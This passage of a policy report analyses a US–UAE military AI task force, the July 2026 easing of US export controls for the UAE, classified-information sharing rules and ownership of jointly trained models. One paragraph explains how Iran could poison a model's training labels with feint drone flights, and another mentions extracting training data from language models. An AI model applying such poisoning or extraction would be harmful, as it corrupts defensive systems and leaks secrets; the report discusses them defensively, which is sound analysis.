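The UAE Ministry of Defence announced a broad set of AI and digital projects in 2026. An office under the assistant minister for digital transformation, technology and AI oversees them, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *UAE defence ministry taps AI to sharpen military planning and operations*. The priorities are planning, data analysis, resource management and better digital infrastructure. The projects are closer to modernising a ministry than to building weapons, and the article gives no product names or delivery dates. Better-organised records could still help Talon Synapse. The office is also a plausible Emirati partner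 for the unit, but neither government has named it as one.

EDGE, the state-owned arms group, has a more concrete project with Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons. They announced a joint venture in November 2025 to build such systems in the UAE. Its first product is the Omen, a drone that takes off vertically and then cruises like an aeroplane. The UAE committed to buying 50, and the companies planned to start production before the end of 2028. A purchase commitment is stronger evidence than a display at a trade fair, but the Omen was not yet available when the war began.

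Three other products come from the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre. Its spin-out firms made their international debut at the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris in June 2026, the month Central Command's officials met AI companies in the region. The institute described the products in a press release, *From Deep Science to Defence Deployment* (2026), carried by Mid-East.Info:

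- TACTICAAI combines satellite images, maps, public information and sensor data, and suggests what a commander should do next.
- SIRBAI coordinates groups of drones so that one operator can supervise many of them.
- CENTAURE.AI connects an organisation's existing cameras and sensors, looks for threats and manages the response.

TACTICAAI and CENTAURE.AI overlap with the task force's work on intelligence support and infrastructure protection, so they are natural candidates for a team that adapts existing software. But the institute named no military customer and gave no test results, so it is hard to judge how well any of the three works or whether any unit uses them.

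The institute says that in all three products AI makes recommendations and "the human decides", but its description of CENTAURE.AI includes "recommending or executing response actions". The institute may have meant only actions such as locking a gate automatically, which may be harmless. A buyer would still need to know which actions the software can take before anyone approves them.

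## The July 2026 easing of US export controls

Military AI needs fast chips, and the best ones come from American companies. The Emirati armed forces needed a US export licence to buy them until 10 July 2026, when a Commerce Department rule dropped the requirement. Central Command announced Talon Synapse 18 days later. The rule also made it easier to export drones, satellites and some military equipment to the UAE.

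The rule amends the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the department's rules on exporting civilian goods with military uses and some military goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a Commerce agency, administers the regulations. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the use. A "licence exception" lets the exporter ship a controlled product without applying for a licence if the shipment meets set conditions.

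The Squire Patton Boggs note *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule mostly widens access to licence exceptions and leaves the underlying licence requirements in place. Some news reports therefore overstated the change when they described military goods and satellites as licence-free for the UAE.

### The UAE's new country group

The regulations place countries of concern in Group D, which includes D:3 for chemical and biological weapons and D:4 for missile technology. The UAE was in both, which made it ineligible for several exceptions. For example, an exporter could not use the exception for temporary shipments to display a drone controlled as missile technology at an Emirati trade show.

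Missile controls apply to drones because a long-range drone is technically similar to a cruise missile. While the UAE was in D:4, exporters faced extra restrictions on anything intended for an Emirati rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres, and Americans faced limits on helping with such projects. The July rule removed the UAE from D:3 and D:4 and ended these restrictions. Exporters can now send certain rockets and drones to the UAE without a licence in some circumstances, according to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026).

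The rule also put the UAE in group A:5, which consists mainly of NATO members and other close allies and does not include Israel or Saudi Arabia. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported for Reuters that the UAE is the only country in the group that does not belong to the international export-control regimes, in which supplier countries agree on what to restrict.

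Exporters shipping to A:5 countries can use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). The exporter must confirm that the product, the buyer and the use all qualify, complete the required certifications and notices, keep records, and report the shipment in a government database. Officials can still see what was shipped and where, but they no longer decide beforehand whether to approve it.

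For the UAE, STA covers some military goods, commercial satellites and spacecraft, and equipment for oil and gas production, desalination and civil nuclear power. It can also cover controlled technology that an American company shares with an Emirati citizen, which US law can treat as an export even if the sharing takes place in the United States. This could help a team of American and Emirati engineers, though it does not authorize sharing classified information.

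### Who is on the approved list

The UAE's place in A:5 comes with a restriction. Only the organisations named in a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the regulations, can use STA or buy advanced computing items without a licence. Advanced computing items are the category that covers leading AI chips and the servers built from them. The Federal Register notice divides the approved organisations as follows:

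- Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, get both benefits. State-owned companies and government contractors do not.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, can receive the chips and servers but cannot use STA. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI get both benefits, as do their subsidiaries. They can use STA to import thermal cameras to guard their data centres, for example.

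The exclusion of state-owned companies matters for military work. The arms group EDGE does not qualify just because the state owns it, and neither would a private firm just because the Emirati government hired it to write software for Talon Synapse.

Other organisations can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The notice does not require the secretary to consult the Pentagon, which is odd for a change justified partly on military grounds.

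If G42 and Core42 do not "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline, they must apply to stay on the list. The rule does not define the phrase, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis by several outside researchers. Majority ownership would not necessarily give those investors control, so G42's status could depend on how the phrase is defined.

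In one sentence of the notice, the bureau also states that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications for chips and servers involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company. MGX is not on the list and still needs licences, but it can expect to get them.

### One server, three buyers

Suppose an American manufacturer has orders for three identical servers, each with eight of Nvidia's leading AI chips. The buyers are the Emirati Ministry of Defence, G42 and a small Abu Dhabi start-up that is not on the list.

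| Buyer | Before 10 July 2026 | From 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | Licence required | No licence required |
| G42 | Licence required | No licence required until 6 April 2027 |
| Unlisted start-up | Licence required | Licence required, unless it joins the list |

Before the rule, the manufacturer would have had to apply for each sale and explain who would use the server and for what. Officials could refuse, or approve the sale with conditions such as security measures and regular reports. G42's server might have shipped under the November 2025 approval, which already allowed the company a limited number of chips. But only an unspecified "first batch" had reached the company by July 2026, according to Just Security.

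Under the rule, the manufacturer can ship to the ministry and to G42 once it has made the usual checks. It still needs to apply for a license to ship to the start-up. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* confirms that this requirement applies to unlisted buyers generally. G42 cannot get around it by ordering the server for the start-up, because the final recipient and every end user must be on the list, though a dealer that only handles the purchase does not have to be.

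The start-up could, however, rent time on G42's server. Since 2009 the bureau had held that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. This would be harmless for an Emirati start-up, but a Chinese company could in principle have done the same, and much of the argument over the rule concerned that possibility.

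### What stays with the State Department

The July rule does not cover most weapons, which the State Department controls under the separate International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). ITAR covers armed drones, missiles, bombs, warships, tanks, combat aircraft such as the F-35 and air-defence systems such as Patriot, along with the technical data and software made specifically for them. The military goods that the Commerce Department controls are generally less sensitive and include unarmed trucks and many aircraft parts.

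For this reason, the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), refers to "Commerce-controlled military items". Morgan Lewis notes that the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner does not authorise exports under either set of rules.

Talon Synapse could need approval under both sets of rules. The Emirati ministry can now buy an ordinary AI server without a licence. The State Department's rules would probably cover a program that the team wrote to guide a missile, but probably not one that summarises public shipping data.

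### The department's reasons and safeguards

The Commerce Department gave both military and commercial reasons. It cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, decades of joint work against Iran, and a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, without saying what that role was. It also expected the change to "better equip the UAE defense establishment" to support American interests in the region.

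The department called the UAE the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and valued its direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) describes that sum as a pledge, which is a much weaker reason for easing controls than money already invested. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to match its spending on AI data centres at home with investment in American ones.

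The department expected the rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, but a single approval can cover tens of thousands of chips, as G42's did in November 2025.

Several safeguards against diversion remain:

- Approval does not override the bans and licence requirements in Part 744 of the regulations, which cover dangerous uses and blacklisted buyers.
- Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China need a licence for leading AI chips wherever they operate. Exporters therefore have to find out who ultimately owns a customer, according to Wise (2026), in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered*.
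- The bureau keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with the Emirati authorities, who run their own trade controls.

These safeguards depend on staff to enforce them. Bloomberg found that the bureau had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm with History of Tech* (2026) reports that the agency's chief also described enforcement as understaffed. With fewer licence applications, staff will have less work but also fewer chances to stop a bad shipment before it leaves.

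### The objections over China

Career staff at the Commerce Department warned of major security risks before the change, but the administration went ahead, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*. Politico's sources were three former officials with knowledge of the staff's reports and two other people. The reports are not public, so it is hard to judge how specific the warnings were. The warnings are consistent with the long delays in licensing chips for the UAE, which suggest that some officials had never been comfortable with the sales.

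Members of Congress complained that the department had not shown its reasoning. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to explain the decision and its risks. Two weeks later, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026), House members told Lutnick that the department had provided no "justification or evidence" that the risk of diversion had fallen. They are right about the evidence, because the Federal Register notice praises Emirati trade controls but gives no inspection results, smuggling figures or other measure of how well the controls work.

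The most serious allegation against G42 is that during the Biden administration it gave Huawei technology that US intelligence officials believed China later used to extend the range of its air-launched missiles. The Financial Times reported this, according to Domino Theory's *Nvidia's AI Chips Finding New Customers*. If true, it is worse than owning Chinese shares or servers, which G42 has since given up at least in part, but the public has only a newspaper's account of what the officials believed. The Domino Theory article also reports that China's air force announced in December 2025 that it would join an exercise in the UAE.

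Just Security argues that earlier limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres were conditions of the export licences, and that these conditions do not cover new chips because an approved company no longer needs a licence for them. Washington would also have less power to insist on protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. The analysis found no new Emirati security commitments or visible concessions on China or Russia in return.

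This objection is stronger than the one about G42's past because it would hold even if G42 had behaved perfectly since 2023. Licence conditions let American officials check on the company, and the July rule replaced most of those checks with trust. However, Just Security cites no case of chips approved for G42 reaching China, so the danger it describes is weaker protection rather than known smuggling.

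The large shipments of chips that critics fear may also be slow to arrive. The analysis estimates that a large data centre in the UAE could become a worse investment than one in the United States if the war delayed construction by six months, raised non-computer building costs by 10 per cent and added a modest insurance premium.

The department did not immediately respond to Reuters, but its notice cites the UAE's commitment to protecting sensitive technology. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026), the Emirati ambassador welcomed the decision and called the UAE "one of the most steadfast US allies". Neither the notice nor the statement addresses remote access. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system would leave no room for debate within the administration over companies like G42. This benefits a buyer who has waited two years for chips, but it also removes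 the step at which officials had raised doubts about Chinese customers.

### Tahnoon and the Trump family's crypto company

Critics also questioned the president's motives. Tahnoon, G42's chairman, reportedly has a large stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said Tahnoon had "secretly bought" 49 per cent of it. According to Just Security, the purchase cost about half a billion dollars and preceded the chip approvals of November 2025. The family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, co-founded the company.

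The second connection is through MGX, which used World Liberty's USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), which carries a CNBC report. USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token meant always to be worth one dollar. A stablecoin's issuer typically puts the dollars it receives into safe investments and keeps the interest. The report does not say what World Liberty earned from the Binance deal, but at an illustrative rate of 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in use.

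Warren called the export rule "corrupt". She cited Trump's financial disclosure and said he had made $263 million in connection with the Emirati deal, out of $1.4 billion from his crypto businesses in 2025. She wanted Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, to testify about it. On the day of the announcement, she and other Senate Democrats also called for hearings on whether Emirati investments had influenced decisions on chips and arms sales.

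CNBC correctly noted that nothing in the rule shows such an influence, but no one would expect a Federal Register notice to show it. Neither CNBC's report nor Freifeld's includes a response from Tahnoon, MGX or the Trump family.

The rule has other plausible explanations. Abu Dhabi had lobbied for better treatment for years, as Semafor reports, and the UAE had just supported the United States in a war. The sentence about MGX is harder to explain, because the notice gives no reason for singling out the company. It may simply reflect MGX's importance as an investor in AI, including in OpenAI and Anthropic. The public evidence does not show that the money bought the rule. But if the reported stake is real, there was a conflict of interest even if it did not affect the rule, because a business partner of the president's family stood to gain from his administration's decision.

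### The November rule on remote access

By early December 2026, there was no known amendment to the UAE's new status and no public enforcement case under it, and Congress had not passed a law to reverse it. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 26 August, still had the government agencies and G42 on the approved list.

However, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote access. The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre "wherever located" if the supplier knows the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived.

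The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its arithmetic, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, less than 1 per cent of the number that Microsoft's planned Emirati data centres had room for. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across linked sites, because the bureau counts the sites together.

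The new requirement almost certainly covers G42, because it is in Part 744, which approved companies must still obey under the July rule. It therefore closes much of the gap that Just Security described four months earlier. A Chinese customer could still rent a smaller amount, and commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see, are exempt. The November rule does not restore the individual security and reporting conditions that came with G42's earlier licence.

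The bureau threatened to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, which gives the UAE a reason to police its own data centres. It named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher risk of diversion, but not the UAE. Data centres already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, so the first real test of enforcement will come after mid-February 2027.

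### Is the rule connected to the task force?

No known public document links the export rule to Talon Synapse. The Federal Register notice and the bureau's July announcement do not mention the task force, Central Command or a joint military team. The case for a connection is that the two announcements came 18 days apart, both drew on the military partnership, and the UAE was supporting the war with Iran.

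The ambassador came closest to connecting the rule with the task force. He said the rule "opens new doors for joint research and development" and an enhanced defence partnership, according to UAE Perspectives. That description fits a team like Talon Synapse, as well as many other possible projects.

The export easing and the task force also have separate histories. The UAE had sought easier access to chips for years before Cooper and Tahnoon first discussed the task force in 2025. Officials may have timed the two announcements to coincide, or both may have followed from the same wartime goodwill. The second explanation is somewhat more likely because it does not require coordination between the Commerce Department and Central Command.

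Whatever the intention, the rule helps the task force because the Emirati Ministry of Defence can buy new AI servers for the team in Abu Dhabi without waiting for a licence. Neither government has said whether the ministry has done so.

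## Questions about shared secrets, control and value

A former senior US defence official, whom DefenseScoop quoted anonymously soon after Talon Synapse was announced, raised the most specific public doubts about it. The official called the description of the team's work "unusually broad" and wondered whether the announcement was mostly "for signaling purposes". The official's biggest questions were what classified information the two countries could share, at what level, who would approve the sharing and which networks the team would use.

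Breaking Defense also quoted an anonymous former senior defence official, who doubted that 20 people would produce much and was "not sure what the Emiratis gain in return". DefenseScoop almost certainly quoted the same person, since its article contains nearly the same sentence about classified information. In that article, the official called the project "a good idea in principle".

Capt. Tim Hawkins, Central Command's spokesman, told DefenseScoop that senior American and Emirati military leaders had long envisioned the initiative as a way to strengthen defence cooperation and get new AI into use faster. The first step was to finalise the memorandum of understanding, which he expected the two sides to sign within weeks. AGSI later reported that the two sides had finalised the agreement in June, which fits his account only if AGSI meant an agreement in principle.

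In his reply, he states a purpose for the project but does not address the questions about secrets. It is unclear whether the reporter asked him those questions. US rules on sharing military information, many of which are public, partly answer some of the questions.

### Who can approve sharing

The United States classifies information at three levels, according to the harm a leak could do to national security. The harm is "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Some intelligence is further restricted to people cleared for a particular source or method. The Pentagon's manual *DoD Information Security Program* (2012, amended January 2025) governs how staff mark and protect this material.

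Keeping all the work unclassified would not remove the need for approval. Some unclassified information, such as technical data under export restrictions, is "controlled". Sharing it with foreigners without approval breaks national policy, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Foreign Disclosure*.

The main public rules on sharing secrets are in the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992). The directive is old, but a June 2026 security checklist in STIG Viewer's *Foreign National (FN) Systems Access* (2026) still cites it. An official can approve a disclosure only if the official's own organisation produced the information and its level is within the limit for the receiving country. The disclosure must also pass five tests:

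- It fits US foreign policy towards that country.
- The United States could tolerate the military damage if the information leaked.
- The other government would protect the information about as well as the United States does.
- The United States would get at least as much value as it gives away.
- The disclosure covers only what its purpose requires.

The limits on the classified information each country may receive are in an annex to a national policy that the Pentagon gives only to officials who need it. The public therefore cannot look up the UAE's limits. The limits also vary by type of information, so a country might be allowed Secret material on joint exercises but only Confidential material on weapons research.

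Cooper cannot approve every release himself. His staff can release Central Command's own reports if they have written authority, but a Defense Intelligence Agency report needs that agency's consent, and intelligence from the wider intelligence community needs approval from its director. Only the defence secretary, the deputy secretary or a special disclosure committee can make exceptions to the policy.

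A commander has more freedom during actual or imminent hostilities. The head of a command such as Cooper's can then disclose material up to Top Secret to an allied force that is actively taking part, if combined combat operations require it. The commander must report the disclosure, and the committee's chair can then restrict further sharing. This exception could have covered urgent warnings to Emirati air defences during Operation Epic Fury. It is poorly suited to a team that develops software over months, because combat rarely depends on showing a programmer classified material immediately.

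For daily work, the team would probably rely on a delegation letter, which specifies who may disclose information, to whom, how and up to what level, and what they must withhold. An American engineer could then show an Emirati colleague a permitted file without asking for a new decision each time. The Emirati government would first have to confirm in writing that the colleague had the right clearance.

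The directive also requires US officials to decide how much classified information an international agreement will involve before they discuss negotiating it. If Central Command followed this rule, by July it had at least a preliminary answer to the critic's question about levels. Until they have approval, officials must also avoid implying any commitment to share secrets. That could partly explain why the July release was so vague, though it would have read much the same if the plan were still undecided.

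### Central Command's partner networks

The critic's question about networks was practical, because the US military does not normally let foreign officers browse its own classified systems. It builds separate networks for material it has marked as releasable to particular countries.

Central Command was running 12 of these networks in August 2022, according to *Collaborative Partner Environment (CPE)*, a briefing by an officer on the project to replace them (Kortabani, 2022). Some connected the United States with one partner and others with several. Data moved within each network but not between networks, so an officer working with several partners could need several accounts.

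The planned replacement was a single environment for releasable information up to Secret. Each file would have a label and its own protection, and the system would check whether a user could open it. An Emirati officer and a British officer could then use the same system and see different files. For an AI team, this is better than a separate network for each partnership because engineers could add a data source by changing permissions rather than building another connection.

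It is unclear how much of the plan Central Command has carried out. The briefing labels a link to a similar British system "Test Data Only", so even sharing with one of the closest US allies was at an early stage. The briefing does not mention the UAE.

A Secret network for the United States and the UAE would be the most natural place for the task force's intelligence work. Some of the infrastructure work could stay unclassified, since a power company's equipment records are sensitive but not US military secrets. The existing partner networks may not have enough computing power to train large models. The Emirati Ministry of Defence can now buy AI servers without a US export licence, but under the disclosure directive, the UAE would have to grant a security clearance to any building that held American secrets, and US security experts would be entitled to review its practices.

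### The agreements with the UAE

Several US–UAE defence agreements are public, at least in outline:

- **Defence cooperation agreement.** The White House's *Joint Statement* records that Tahnoon and John Bolton, then his American counterpart, announced the entry into force of the updated agreement. The Pentagon said it set "the magnitude and conditions" of the US military presence, according to Ahram Online's *US, UAE strike new defense accord*.
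- **Technology security plan.** Under this plan, a Pentagon agency advises the UAE on protecting sensitive military technology, including equipment that comes from the United States. Officials signed it at one of the two countries' annual military dialogues, according to GovConExec's *US, UAE Sign Technological Security Agreement at Annual Military Dialogue*.
- **Technical arrangement.** The two defence ministries signed this in October 2024 to set up "frameworks for military cooperation", according to the UAE Ministry of Defence's *Signing of Technical Arrangement Agreement Between the UAE and the United States* (2024). The ministry did not explain what the frameworks cover.
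- **Letter of intent.** The May 2025 letter on the Major Defense Partnership left the terms for later.

The most relevant agreement would be a general security of information agreement, in which two governments promise to protect each other's secrets. Public descriptions of the four agreements above do not mention one. Some equivalent almost certainly exists, because the UAE operates American Patriot and THAAD missile defences, and the United States would have required security terms before handing over their classified manuals. Those terms could be in the individual sales agreements, which the disclosure directive allows. If so, the task force would need its own terms, because a promise to protect missile manuals would not cover intelligence reports.

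The technology security plan is the nearest public precedent, but it mainly protects equipment. An AI team also needs rules for what it creates from both countries' information.

### A radar track and a satellite report

Extending the report's earlier example of a drone attack on a gas plant shows why such rules are difficult to write. An Emirati radar picks up a small object over the Gulf. A US satellite report, classified Secret, describes a drone launch in southern Iran an hour earlier. At 50 metres per second, the drone would have flown 180 kilometres by now, which matches the object's distance from the launch site. A model that receives both the radar data and the satellite report can conclude that the object is probably the drone.

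The combination would be valuable. In the earlier example, the radar software correctly flagged about 25 attack drones in a day and raised 20 false alarms, so only 55 per cent of its warnings were right. Suppose, again using invented figures, that satellites detect the launches of 60 per cent of attack drones, and that 2 per cent of harmless tracks match a launch report by coincidence.

About 15 of the 25 real drones would then match a satellite report, along with an average of 0.4 of the 20 false alarms. If radar and satellites make their mistakes independently, a warning with a match would be right 15 times out of 15.4, or about 97 per cent of the time. An operator who would hesitate over warnings that are right 55 per cent of the time could act on these.

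**Who may see the warning?** That depends on which details it includes. "Launched from this site at 14.10" repeats the satellite report, so Emirati operators could see it only if the United States had approved releasing that report. "Probable attack drone, five minutes from the gas plant" reveals much less, and an American disclosure officer could approve warnings of that type in advance.

Central Command already shares threat warnings with regional forces through an air-defence cell in Qatar, based in a centre that includes representatives of 17 nations, according to JNS's *CENTCOM establishes air missile defense operations cell in Qatar*. The United States also opened a joint air-defence command post with Bahrain in December 2025, according to CENTCOM's *U.S., Bahrain Open New Bilateral Combined Command Post for Air Defense* (2025). These arrangements are good precedents for sharing a model's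 warnings, but not for sharing the model itself.

If Saudi Arabia asked for the same warning, both partners would have to agree to share it. The directive prohibits US officials from disclosing combined information without the consent of everyone who contributed to it.

**Does the model contain secrets?** In this example it does, because the model has to store the satellites' 60 per cent detection rate to calculate its 97 per cent. An Emirati engineer who opened the model could read that rate without seeing a satellite report. Iran would probably value the rate more than any single report, because it shows that the satellites miss four launches in ten.

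Hiding the inside of the model would help only partly, because Emirati operators could count how many of the drones that reached them had come with a high-confidence warning. After a few weeks they would have a good estimate of the 60 per cent. The United States could make this harder by showing only "high" or "low" confidence, or by delaying some details, but the warning would then be less useful.

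The UAE has the same problem. American engineers could learn from the model which kinds of drones the Emirati radar tends to miss, and the UAE may not want even a close partner to know this.

A large neural network spreads what it has learned across millions or billions of numbers, so nobody can read a detection rate directly from them. But people can still extract some information from a network. For example, researchers have got language models to reproduce passages from their training data.

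It therefore matters whether a model only reads classified material or also trains on it. Training changes a model, while reading a report to answer a question leaves it the same, provided the system deletes the report and the answer. The Decoder reported that military models had so far only read classified data, but that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train on it. MIT Technology Review, quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, warned that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become "embedded into the models themselves".

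The Pentagon planned to limit this risk by keeping ownership of the data, requiring clearances for any company staff who saw it, and testing the models on unclassified data first. The results would be separate military versions of the companies' models, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. Those plans were for American companies, whereas in Abu Dhabi a second government would also have secrets in the model and a claim to the result.

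The 1992 directive does not mention trained models, but its definition of classified equipment includes equipment whose operation or testing could reveal classified information. The model in the example would fit that definition if the satellites' detection rate was secret. The team would then have to treat the whole model as classified, even if it had learned mostly from ordinary radar recordings.

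**Who keeps a jointly trained model if the partnership ends?** There is no public answer. Under the directive's general conditions, the UAE could use American information only for agreed purposes and could not pass it to another country without permission. These conditions protect the satellite reports, but they do not establish which government owns a model trained partly on them.

Even if the reports were deleted, the model would still contain what it had learned from them. In the simple example an engineer could remove one number, but the only dependable method for a large neural network would be to retrain it without the American data, which could be expensive and would make the model less accurate.

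A better arrangement would be to build the system in two parts from the start. The UAE would own a model trained on its own radar data. The United States would keep the satellite figures on its own server, combine them with the radar model's output and send back a warning. If the partnership ended, each country could keep its own part.

The UAE, which wants AI platforms of its own, might dislike this design because the accuracy of its warnings would fall back from 97 to 55 per cent if the Americans left. But the United States could easily insist on the split under the disclosure rules. A delegation letter can specify which forms of software may be released and restrict some items to finished, tested products. Emirati members could then use an American program without seeing how it worked, though they would find it hard to check or repair.

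### Protecting the network from Iran

Iranian hackers could try to steal the team's data, disrupt its work or alter its models. Theft would probably damage trust between the partners most, because each government would want to know whether the other's mistake had caused it. The disclosure directive requires a receiving country to report any known or suspected leak of American secrets promptly and fully. The US organisation that produced the information must then assess the damage.

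A joint network is roughly as secure as its less careful partner, because an intruder needs only one working password from either country. Zero trust, the approach in Central Command's 2022 plan, reduces the damage by checking every request even after a user has logged in. An intruder with a radar engineer's password could then open the radar files but not the satellite reports.

Disconnecting the network from the internet entirely would be safest, but the team needs fresh data from radars and other sensors, and each connection or memory stick gives an intruder another way in. The team may also have to exchange data with Central Command's headquarters in Florida, some of it possibly through undersea cables. US specialists assessed four commercial cable landing stations for the UAE in fiscal year 2022 and helped the country identify the assets it most needed to protect, according to *DISA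 collaborates across the department to remove critical asset blind spots* (Bullock, 2022). Encryption would stop someone at a landing station from reading the traffic, but not from cutting it off.

Iran might also be able to mislead a model without entering the network. If it repeatedly flew drones towards the Emirati coast and turned them back, and the team labelled those tracks as harmless, the next version of the model could learn to ignore the first part of a real attack. Encryption and passwords would not prevent this. The team would need people who understood Iranian tactics to check the labels, and it would have to test each new version on data from past attacks before using it.

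### What each side might gain

The critic thought that access to Emirati data and intelligence would be useful to Central Command. US rules more or less require such a benefit, since a disclosure must bring the United States at least as much value as it gives away. The directive lists an exchange of information as one example of such a benefit. The UAE has plenty to offer, including its recordings of Iranian drone attacks and its knowledge of Iranian networks inside the country.

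The benefits to the UAE are less obvious. In the short term, it would gain most from better warnings, particularly if they drew on American satellites. Emirati staff would also learn how the US military tests and uses AI, and Emirati systems would become easier to connect to American ones. But under the disclosure rules, the UAE could end up supplying raw data and receiving only finished programs and filtered warnings, which would be a poor exchange unless the programs were very good.

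The UAE may also see the task force as part of a larger exchange with the United States. The July rule had just eased chip exports after delays that frustrated Emirati leaders, as Just Security reported. A small joint team would strengthen that relationship and require little from the UAE. In that case, the critic's suspicion of "signaling" would be partly right, though the project could still produce useful software.

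Judging by Central Command's earlier units, 20 people are probably enough to adapt one or two nearly finished programs, but the disclosure rules could limit how many of them can work on each. If a tool needed satellite data that the Emirati members could not see, only the Americans could work on that part. The team might also need a disclosure officer and someone to run its network, which would leave fewer people to build tools.

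The critic wanted "fielded, scaled capabilities" and a timetable for them. That is a lot to ask of a new team, but it is fair because Cooper called the project a historic milestone. Although a trial of one unclassified program would not meet that standard, it would show that the partners could agree on data, access and ownership.

### When one partner uses the tool alone

Either country might use a jointly built program in an operation the other had no part in. The UAE could connect the drone detector to its own air defences and shoot down a civilian aircraft by mistake. Or the United States could use Emirati radar data to plan a strike on Iran, and Iran might retaliate against the UAE.

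In both cases, the country that fired would be responsible under international law for what its forces did, and the partner that helped build the tool would not automatically share that responsibility. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another break international law is responsible for helping if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful for the helper. Supplying a detector that later fails would not normally meet that test, but a state might meet it by continuing to maintain the detector after learning that its partner was using it for unlawful attacks.

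Finding out what happened in a strike could be harder than applying the law to it. The UAE has not confirmed the strikes on Iran that news outlets have reported, and the Pentagon has withheld its report on the school in Minab. If a joint tool contributed to a mistake, the partner that did not fire might not learn enough to fix the software. A good memorandum would require both sides to keep records of each tool's use and share them after an accident. It would also specify who could approve updates and whether either side could suspend a tool's use.

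It could also limit what each tool may be used for. A program that looks for hackers on a power company's network could also help a government monitor journalists. Microsoft's deal with G42 reportedly bans surveillance, which is a commercial precedent for this kind of limit. The disclosure directive already limits the use of American information to agreed purposes, but this may not cover a tool built entirely from Emirati data.

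International commitments on military AI offer little extra help. The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) calls for armed forces to use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control", according to the text published by Japan's Foreign Ministry. The U.S. State Department's November 2023 list of supporters does not include the UAE. Breaking Defense reported that the number of supporters had risen from 46 to 53 by early 2024, including Bahrain. The UAE may have joined since.

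The UAE did not join the most recent declaration on military AI, at least at first. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. The declaration, published as REAIM (2026), accepts that military AI can improve the protection of civilians and calls for a better shared understanding of its risks. The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45 countries, without the UAE or the United States.

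The UAE did endorse a general AI declaration in New Delhi that month, along with the United States, China and 83 other countries, according to The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026). The declaration's subjects include economic growth, science and "secure and trusted AI", which are very different from rules for a shared military tool.

The missing signatures are weak evidence of how either country would behave. The United States has its own policy on autonomous weapons whether or not it signs a summit declaration, and Reuters reported that tensions between Washington and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign. For Talon Synapse, a few specific duties in the memorandum, such as keeping records and reporting accidents, would be more useful than another signature on a general declaration.

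## The launch and the public record since August 2026

Central Command has published no known notice that Task Force Talon Synapse opened. The evidence that it did is one sentence from AGSI, which reported in September 2026 that the unit had launched in late August. AGSI also wrote that the two sides had finalised their agreement in June, which is hard to reconcile with what Central Command's spokesman told reporters in July.

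### How good is the late-August date?

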